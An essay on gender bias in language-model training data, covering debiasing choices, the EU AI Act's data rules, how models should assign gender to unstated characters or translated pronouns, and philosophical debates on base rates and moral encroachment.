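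The complaint about engineers' values is also stronger against some changes than others. Weighting the archive to match today's 55 per cent replaces poor evidence about today's doctors with better evidence, such as a medical register, so opponents of debiasing can't object that it ignores the evidence. An engineer who aims for 50 per cent has to defend that figure on other grounds, such as fairness or the effect on readers. Opponents are right that the two kinds of change differ, and to ask developers which one they are making.

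### Choices made before training

Critics reply that every corpus reflects people's choices about which newspapers to scan, which websites to copy, which languages to include and which pages to throw away. A filter meant to remove pornography may also remove pages about childbirth or breast cancer, and with them some mentions of doctors who treat women. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard point out that training data often comes from whatever is available on the internet, or from records an organisation kept for some other purpose.

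Using every document exactly once is still a choice about weights. The older period makes up half of the invented archive only because that many of its documents survived. Giving each calendar year equal weight, or giving recent years more, would be just as faithful to the individual documents but would produce a different share of men. The right weighting depends on what the model is for, so it can't be determined from the archive alone.

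Such choices can follow an ideal without anyone noticing, as the history of surveys shows. Chasalow and Levy describe *Middletown*, a bestselling 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, by Helen and Robert Lynd. The Lynds wanted a city "as representative as possible of contemporary American life". They chose Muncie, though they called its small Black and foreign-born population unusual for an American industrial city, and then left the Black residents out of their results. One table reports whether schoolchildren agreed that the white race is the best on earth, with a note that it includes no answers from Black pupils. A Minnesota newspaper still praised the study as "unbiased and scientific".

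Gallup's early polls had a similar fault. Chasalow and Levy cite the historian Sarah Igo's suggestion that the polls included too few women, Black people, immigrants and people on low incomes, partly because these groups did not fit the pollsters' idea of a voter. So a person can interpret the data honestly and still get a skewed answer because of an earlier decision about whom to count.

This reply refutes the claim that a corpus is free of anyone's choices. It is much weaker against the claim that a corpus faithfully records the documents in it, since choosing documents doesn't falsify them. It also doesn't show that all choices are equally good. Removing duplicate pages and removing all pages by women are both choices, but people can justify removing duplicates without relying on any view about gender. And if selection makes a corpus partial, then a corpus that developers have selected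 to look balanced is partial too.

### The view from nowhere

A related criticism is that text by particular people, in particular places and jobs, starts to look as if nobody in particular wrote it once a program merges it into one set of numbers. *The African Woman is Rhythmic and Soulful* (2024), a study of bias in text written by language models, takes up this point from Donna Haraway, a feminist theorist who critiqued scientific objectivity in 1988. The paper argues that a model embodies the viewpoints in its training data, while viewpoints missing from the data become "disembodied".

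Some feminist philosophers argue that research becomes more objective when it starts from the experience of people whom the usual sources leave out. Suppose male surgeons wrote most of the accounts of surgery in an archive. Every sentence could be true, yet the accounts might describe long hours as a sign of dedication and never mention who looked after the surgeons' children. A woman who left surgery after having a child would notice that omission sooner than they would, and her account would improve the evidence by the surgeons' own standards.

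*The African Woman is Rhythmic and Soulful* argues that adding data without considering what it represents is unlikely to make models fairer. For example, if another million documents from the older period were added to the archive, it would include many more women, but men's share of the doctors in it would still rise.

Where a claim comes from does not decide whether it is true. Male surgeons, for example, can count the beds in a ward correctly. The critics have standpoints too, so if a standpoint were enough to discredit a claim, their own claims would also fail. The criticism is easier to defend as advice about where to look for errors. It gives researchers a reason to doubt that the archive is complete, but they still have to check, for instance by comparing the archive with payrolls or interviewing women who worked in the hospitals. Used this way, the criticism concerns whether the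 text is a true account as well as whether it is free of values.

### When exclusion looks like nature

People can also misunderstand the cause of an accurate number. If medical schools admit few women, there will be few women doctors, and truthful reporters will mention few. A reader who doesn't know about the admissions policy may wrongly conclude that women lack the talent or the wish to practise medicine.

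Chasalow and Levy give an example from life insurance, based on the work of the historian Dan Bouk. In the 1880s, thousands of African Americans applied to large American insurers, which charged them the same premiums as white customers but offered only two-thirds of the standard benefit. These terms are fair in the insurers' own sense only if the chance of a payout is 1.5 times as high as for white customers. The insurers supported their policy with the 1870 census and other data, which did show higher death rates among African Americans. Slavery had ended only a few years before that census, and discrimination continued.

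The insurers then claimed that the difference would last for ever. Bouk calls this "fatalizing", because it turned statistics about the past into a group's fate. African American activists and their allies argued that death rates could change, so data from the time of slavery couldn't represent people living in freedom. They also argued that equal treatment was a matter of right, even if the difference in death rates was real and persisted. From 1884, they won laws against the insurers' practice in several Northern states.

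These two answers apply to different claims about old text. The possibility of change is an argument about representativeness, or whether the period that produced the data still resembles the period in which someone wants to use it. New data can settle that. The argument from rights doesn't depend on the data. It would apply even if the data perfectly represented today's doctors, if an employer used the 55 per cent as a reason to prefer a man.

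One rejoinder is that a language model's higher probability for "he" after "doctor" only describes word use, and that a reader who infers from it that women can't do the job is adding a claim about ability. This is fair as a description of word counts, but anyone who uses the counts to predict the future also assumes that whatever produced them still operates. A hospital that ranked today's applicants by their similarity to its past doctors would be assuming this, whether or not anyone there believed that men make better doctors.

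Such a hospital could also make its own forecast come true. If it hired fewer women because its past doctors were men, its future records would again contain mostly men, and the next model would learn from those records. The insurers' smaller payouts likewise left bereaved Black families with less money, which probably harmed their health. Chasalow and Levy point out that treating past data as representative of the future affects that future, even if the data are accurate now.

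A health service planning breast or prostate screening needs the actual rates of disease in women and men, whatever caused them, and would harm patients by assuming they were equal. So the argument from exclusion gives no general reason to discard a statistical pattern. It does show that anyone relying on a pattern needs to know what produced it and whether it will last, and that people may have a right not to have it used against them in some decisions, such as hiring.

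### Can any learning method be free of values?

Even a perfect corpus would not determine what a program should learn from it. Someone has to decide what the program should predict, which mistakes count as serious, and how much weight to give the past relative to the present.

A program that selects doctors for interview can reject fewer good applicants by interviewing more weak ones. The archive can't determine how many wasted interviews are worth one wrongly rejected doctor. Giving both mistakes the same weight is also a judgment about their importance, although it may not feel like one to the programmer.

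The full title of *Position* (2026) makes a more general claim, that every ground truth is "a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth". A ground truth is the set of answers that developers treat as correct when they train or test a model. The title's contrast is too sharp for a case like the share of men among doctors. People did construct the category "doctor", and they could have included or excluded dentists and retired physicians. But once they have settled the definition, the share of men among those who meet it doesn't depend on what anyone wants it to be, and 72.5 per cent would still be the wrong figure for today.

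Values therefore enter when people choose the question and decide what to do with the answer, though they needn't enter the answer itself. Leaving the text alone involves these choices too, so it isn't neutral and needs a defence. This doesn't show that altering the text is better, because whoever alters it also chooses a question and a use. Both sides should say what they have chosen, and European law now requires developers of some systems to do much the same.

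### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for the data used in high-risk AI systems, including systems for recruiting people and assessing job applicants. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The page's summary, which is not legally binding, omits "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible", making the duty sound stricter than it is.

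The article does name a population, at least in outline. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must judge their data in view of the system's intended purpose. Where this applies, the data must have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. The data must also reflect the place and setting of use as far as the purpose requires. For a program that screens applicants to a hospital in Lyon, the relevant population is the people likely to apply there, not everyone who ever wrote about doctors or everyone the hospital hired in the past. The provider of a program trained on the invented archive couldn't comply just by showing that it had copied the archive faithfully.

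Article 10 requires providers to have suitable practices for dealing with their design choices, the origin of their data and their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". They must also examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to prevent or reduce them. The article doesn't use the word "objective". Its rules treat a dataset as the result of choices that somebody has to explain, which is close to the critics' position.

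*Recital 67* in the Act's preamble, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also states that biases can be inherent in datasets, "especially when historical data is being used". It warns that systems can gradually increase these biases when their results feed into later data, as with the hospital that learns from its own hiring. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties of their own.

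The article sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative", and no rule requires half of the people in the data to be women. The article also leaves open whether the data must match the makeup of the applicants or only include every relevant group. Providers may combine several datasets to meet the standard, so using one skewed archive isn't automatically unlawful.

Article 10 also covers much less than its wording might suggest. It applies to high-risk systems, so it does not govern whether a chatbot uses "he" or "she" in an ordinary story. When a company builds a recruitment tool on a general-purpose language model, it is less clear how far the duty extends to the text another company used to train that model. For systems developed without training a model, the requirements apply only to the test data. A separate rule requires the builder of a high-risk system and the supplier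 of its model to agree in writing on the information the builder needs to comply. This rule exempts suppliers of many free and open-source components, but not suppliers of general-purpose models.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

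| Type of system | When Article 10 applies |
|---|---|
| Systems in listed high-risk uses, including recruitment | From 2 December 2027 |
| Systems that are, or are safety components of, certain regulated products | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly after it |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if unchanged |

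A private employer could therefore buy a recruitment system in 2027 and keep using it without Article 10 ever applying, as long as the system's design never changed significantly. Laws against sex discrimination in employment would still cover the employer's decisions.

The same regulation makes it easier to look for bias. Under a new Article 4a, companies may process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. EU data law does not class a person's sex as sensitive data, so companies could already compare results for women and men. The new permission matters more for finding a harm that affects, say, Black women but not white women.

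## What should a model assume when a person's gender is not stated?

What a model should assume depends on the task. A prediction of someone's gender should give the odds, a translation should show both genders or avoid the choice, and a hiring program should leave gender out. Stories are harder because an invented surgeon has no gender until somebody chooses one. Even a complete record of who works as a surgeon wouldn't determine what gender the character should be.

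Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a short story about a surgeon without stating the surgeon's gender. The developer could have the model match women's share of the surgical workforce, use women and men equally, avoid gender, or ask the user. If the developer chooses none of these, the result depends on the model's training. Most of OLMo 3's English narratives had more women than the workforce figures, while other models' Hindi scripts had more men than local people expect.

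### Matching the workforce

If 30 per cent of surgeons were women (an invented figure), a model that matched this share would make the surgeon a woman in about 30 of every hundred stories. It would have to choose the gender at random in that proportion, because always picking the more likely gender would make every surgeon a man. Someone would have to read many stories to tell whether the model met this standard, because a single story can't match the share.

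A model that matches the current share of men and women in a profession would give readers an accurate idea of that profession. This standard suits a simulated hospital, or fiction with a stated time and place. It can mislead readers who live elsewhere, and those who assume the share won't change.

The developer also has to decide whose workforce to match. Gadhia and colleagues compared OLMo 3 with American labour statistics for 2025 as a reference point, not a target, and they warn that other labour markets may differ a good deal. In the survey by Kazemi and colleagues, American respondents said secretaries are mostly women, while Indian respondents said they are mostly men. A chatbot that used American proportions for a story set in Delhi would get the typical secretary's gender wrong. The survey recorded perceptions, and only 30 of its 695 respondents were American, but their answers correlated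 at 0.95 with official figures across 12 occupations.

Some countries lack good official figures. Kazemi and colleagues had no comparable statistics for Kenya or Nigeria. In India, the correlation between the survey and official statistics was 0.89 for five formal jobs, including doctor and engineer, but only 0.42 for all 12 occupations. They attribute the lower correlation to labour surveys that undercount women in informal work. If they are right, a model that matched the Indian statistics would repeat the undercount.

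The year and the job category matter too. A model writing a story about a young surgeon, for instance, should use women's share of recently qualified surgeons. Statistical categories are often broader than the word in the prompt, so Gadhia and colleagues had to compare "scientist" with all life, physical and social science occupations.

Asking for realism doesn't solve these problems. Kazemi and colleagues told eight models to match the actual demographics of each job in the country named. The correlation between the models' scripts and the local survey changed by −0.19 to +0.01, so no model improved noticeably.

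### Using women and men equally

A model that makes half of the surgeons in its stories women needs no labour statistics and treats neither gender as the exception. This rule suits stories with no particular setting. It could mislead a reader who treats the stories as evidence about the profession, and it would be a poor rule for a novel set in a 1955 hospital.

The developer must still decide whether to make the numbers of men and women equal across all characters or within each job. Half of a model's characters could be women even if every surgeon was a man and every nurse a woman. Equality within each job prevents that, but it also makes half of the midwives men, although most real midwives are women.

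Equal numbers are hard to get by instruction. When Kazemi and colleagues asked for "diverse and balanced representation across genders", seven of the eight models overrepresented women. For GPT-5.1, the correlation with the local survey fell from 0.45 to −0.22, which means the model weakly reversed the usual ranking of jobs instead of ignoring it. Telling it not to default to a male protagonist gave a correlation of −0.09. The researchers did not test an unrelated instruction, so part of the change could come from adding any instruction.

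Equal numbers have another advantage when the surgeon is a real person. Imagine a program that translates Turkish letters about surgeons into English and has to print "he" or "she" without further clues. If *s* is women's share of the surgeons and *q* is the share of letters in which the program prints "she", its error rate is

$$E=s(1-q)+(1-s)q$$

With women at 30 per cent of surgeons, the rules compare as follows.

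| Rule | Wrong about women | Wrong about men | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "he" | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| "She" at random in 30% of letters | 70% | 30% | 42% |
| "She" at random in 50% of letters | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The most accurate rule makes all of its mistakes about women. Choosing between the genders with equal probability is the only rule here that is wrong equally often about women and men, but it gets half the letters wrong. Matching the workforce is neither the most accurate rule nor the most even-handed. All of these error rates are too high for a reference letter, which is a good reason for the program not to guess.

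A program doesn't have to guess a person's gender to make a forecast either. If 30 per cent of surgeons are women, it can give a 30 per cent probability that the next surgeon on duty will be a woman, whereas 50 per cent would be wrong.

### Avoiding gender, or asking

A model can avoid stating a gender by writing "the surgeon" and "they", or by having the surgeon narrate in the first person. This works well for summarising a CV or describing the ideal candidate for a job, where gender should play no part. It also works for translation when the target language allows it, but Spanish and French often don't.

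When a story doesn't state a character's gender, readers may assume one, as many do in the riddle about the surgeon and the injured boy. A story that avoids gender could therefore leave a reader's stereotype unchallenged, while a story about a woman surgeon would at least contradict it. Avoiding gender also becomes awkward in a longer story whose characters have names, parents and lovers.

Asking is the best way to get a real person's gender right, so it suits a letter about a particular surgeon. But the user may not know, and could reply with the same guess the model would have made. For a story, many users won't care, and a chatbot that asks about every unspecified detail soon becomes tiresome. In hiring, asking would do harm because it gives the program a fact it shouldn't use, and in forecasting there is nobody to ask.

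### Judging a person by the group

A program that prints "he" for a real surgeon whose gender is not stated treats a fact about most surgeons as a fact about this one. Philosophers disagree about whether people may reason this way. Much of their debate concerns race, but the arguments also apply to gender and work.

One side holds that ignoring base rates, the frequencies of a trait in the relevant group, is an error of reasoning. Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, takes an example from a CIA training text. A pilot identifies an attacking fighter as Cambodian. Such identifications are right 80 per cent of the time, but 85 per cent of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese. Out of 100 fighters, the pilot would correctly identify 12 of the 15 Cambodian ones and mistake 17 of the 85 Vietnamese ones for Cambodian. The probability that the fighter was Cambodian is therefore

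$$\frac{0.8\times 15}{0.8\times 15+0.2\times 85}=\frac{12}{29}\approx 41\%$$

Most people who are given this problem answer well above 50 per cent, because they overlook how rare Cambodian fighters are.

Gendler then describes a dinner that the historian John Hope Franklin hosted at the Cosmos Club in Washington in 1995, the night before he was due to receive the Presidential Medal of Freedom. That evening, a woman gave him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Franklin was one of the club's very few Black members, and nearly all of its many attendants were Black. The woman's guess that he was an attendant fitted the base rates, but it was false and insulting.

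Gendler argues that this creates a dilemma for people who reject racial inequality but live in a society shaped by it. They can ignore such frequencies and reason badly, or learn them and spend mental effort holding back the associations that follow. Gendler concludes that such a society "appears to make it impossible to be both rational and equitable". Gendler intends the argument to cover any widespread way of classifying people that a person rejects, so it also applies to occupational stereotypes.

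However, the drawbacks of holding back associations apply to human minds. The dilemma is less severe for software, because a model can keep a frequency for answering questions about the workforce while its developer prevents that frequency from affecting a particular decision, as Karvonen and Marks did for hiring.

### Do moral stakes raise the evidence a belief needs?

Other philosophers deny that the woman at the club reasoned well. They hold a view called moral encroachment, on which the evidence needed to justify a belief depends partly on the belief's moral stakes. Basu, in *Radical Moral Encroachment*, imagines a club with 500 guests, five of them Black, and 50 staff, all of them Black. The probability that a Black person there is a member of staff is 50/55, or 91 per cent. A 90 per cent chance of rain is enough to justify believing that it will rain, so these philosophers need to explain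 why 91 per cent isn't enough here.

Basu's answer starts from a rule about evidence. A person may believe a claim *p* on evidence *E* only if

$$P(p\mid E)\ge t$$

where *t* is a threshold that depends on the situation. If a waiter is "pretty sure" that a dish contains no nuts, that is enough for a diner who merely dislikes them, but not for one with a deadly allergy. The evidence is the same and the threshold differs. Basu argues that the risk of wronging someone raises the threshold too. The woman's belief then lacked sufficient evidence, and the conflict between morality and reason disappears.

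The threshold doesn't fully capture Basu's view, because Basu also thinks the belief about the guest stays objectionable however high the percentage is. If Basu is right, the problem is the kind of evidence, not the amount.

Bolinger's *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations* gives an account of acceptance that is easier to apply to software. Accepting a claim means taking it for granted and no longer considering that it might be false, so someone can be 91 per cent confident that a man is an attendant without accepting it. Bolinger argues that a person whose only evidence is a statistic isn't entitled to accept a claim if being certain of it would change what they ought to do.

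The translation program shows how the test works. Let *p* be the probability that the surgeon is a man, *L* the harm of calling a woman surgeon "he", and *k* the cost of asking the user. If the program were certain, it should print "he". It may proceed as if it were certain only when

$$(1-p)\,L\le k$$

If a guess has a 70 per cent chance of being right, guessing is justified only if a mistake would be at most 3.3 times as bad as the bother of a question. At 95 per cent, the mistake could be up to 20 times as bad. Base rates still matter on this account, but they must be very lopsided to justify a guess that could do real harm.

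Bolinger argues that the harm is often greater than one incident suggests. A single mistake about Franklin might be trivial, but many people make the same mistake about the same group, and those mistakes together deprive its members of chances to show their standing. The translation rule that always prints "he" has this effect, since all its errors are about women.

Two of Bolinger's variations also suggest when a guess is acceptable. In one, a club member walks towards someone who looks like an attendant, knowing that a nameplate will confirm or correct the guess before they speak. A guess in a draft that the user will check is similar, and easier to defend than the same guess in a letter that goes straight to an employer. In the other, Franklin wears a staff uniform to a Halloween party. Mistaking him for staff no longer wrongs him, because he chose to wear something that publicly means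 "staff". Pronouns in an email signature are likewise a fairer basis for "he" than a job title, because the writer chose them to convey gender.

### Is the fault in the belief or in the act?

The main objection to moral encroachment is that moral stakes affect what people should do, not what they should believe. The woman could have been 91 per cent sure that Franklin was an attendant and still looked for someone in uniform.

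Enoch and Spectre, in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, make a version of this objection to the claim that a belief can itself wrong someone. They argue that moral rules apply to beliefs only indirectly, through something related such as a rude act, a racist attitude or a failure to look for more evidence. In their example, a colleague spills wine on a recovering drinker, whose partner smells it that evening. Suppose the partner's confidence that the drinker has relapsed rises from 10 to 80 per cent, but the partner stops short of believing it. The drinker would be hurt in much the same way as if the partner did believe it. A higher threshold for belief can't explain this, because the partner never formed the belief, and it is implausible that morality requires the partner to stay at 10 per cent whatever the evidence. They do not reject every form of moral encroachment, some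 of which don't claim that beliefs wrong people.

Basu replies with the example of someone who announces that women are bad drivers but promises never to treat a woman differently. Basu says the belief is insulting even if the speaker keeps the promise. The example is weaker than it looks, because the insult may come from the act of announcing the belief, or from the crude generalisation, for which the speaker gives no evidence.

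Bolinger's better reply is that people who accept a claim stop looking for evidence against it and are ready to act on it, so accepting it already exposes others to the risk of a mistake. Bolinger can therefore link belief to action without claiming that a private thought harms anyone. Enoch and Spectre could agree with much of this, since they allow that people can have a moral duty to keep looking for evidence.

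In *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, Gardiner argues that ordinary standards of evidence already explain what goes wrong. For example, a consultant visits a firm where almost every woman employee is an administrative assistant, sees a woman in the corridor and concludes that she is an administrative assistant. The statistic supports at most the conclusion that she probably is. Even "probably" may be too strong if the consultant ignores other evidence, such as her lab coat or the private office she has just left. People tend to give gender too much weight and overlook better evidence.

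Gardiner also thinks that moral encroachment licenses odd combinations of beliefs. A teacher who expects half of a class to do better than average, but declines to expect the other half to do worse, is reasoning badly, even if the motive may be kind. *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* raises a different problem. High moral stakes seem to make some racial generalisations easier to justify rather than harder, so moral encroachment may not always protect people from being judged by their group.

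The two sides disagree less about translation programs than their arguments suggest. Printing "he" is an act, so its moral stakes matter even if moral stakes never affect what we should believe. A base rate of 70 per cent men supports "probably a man", but a reader takes "he" to mean that the person is a man. Someone who insists on base rates can therefore accept a program that estimates 70 per cent without choosing between "he" and "she". The dispute hardly arises for an invented surgeon, because neglecting a base rate is an error only when there is something to estimate.

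### Showing both translations

Google Translate gives both a feminine and a masculine translation in some cases. Google announced this change in December 2018. It covered Turkish sentences such as the one about the doctor, and single English words such as "surgeon" when translated into French, Italian, Portuguese or Spanish. Users can choose between the two translations without having to answer a question first.

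According to Google's current help page, Translate offers both feminine and masculine forms for single words in several languages, and for short phrases and sentences in fewer. The feature does not yet work with every Translate option. Google lists the two forms alphabetically by their gender labels, so in English the feminine comes first whatever the job. This avoids presenting the more likely gender as the main answer and the other as an alternative.

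In December 2025, Google rebuilt Translate around its Gemini models, as Slator's *Google Translate Gets Major Gemini Boost* reports. The announced improvements were in translating idioms, slang and conversational language, so the upgrade is not evidence that Translate now handles unstated gender differently.

Showing every possibility becomes impractical in longer texts. A sentence about one person needs two versions, but a letter that mentions five people of unstated gender needs 2⁵, or 32. A better design for letters might show one version and let the user switch each person's gender separately. Google's feature also offers only feminine and masculine forms. In 2018 the company said it was thinking about non-binary gender but had left it out of the launch.

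A chatbot could treat the surgeon story similarly, by choosing a gender, writing the story and offering to change it. It would still need a rule for the first version, which most users would probably keep. Kazemi and colleagues call the choice of target a value judgement and want companies, policymakers and the affected communities to make it openly. Following a local survey repeats patterns that the people surveyed may be trying to change, while aiming for balance imposes the developers' values on the places where people use the model. For a story with no setting, equal numbers of men and women seem the easiest choice to defend, because they don't impose one country's workforce on everyone else. Once the user names a place and a year, the workforce there at that time is the better guide.
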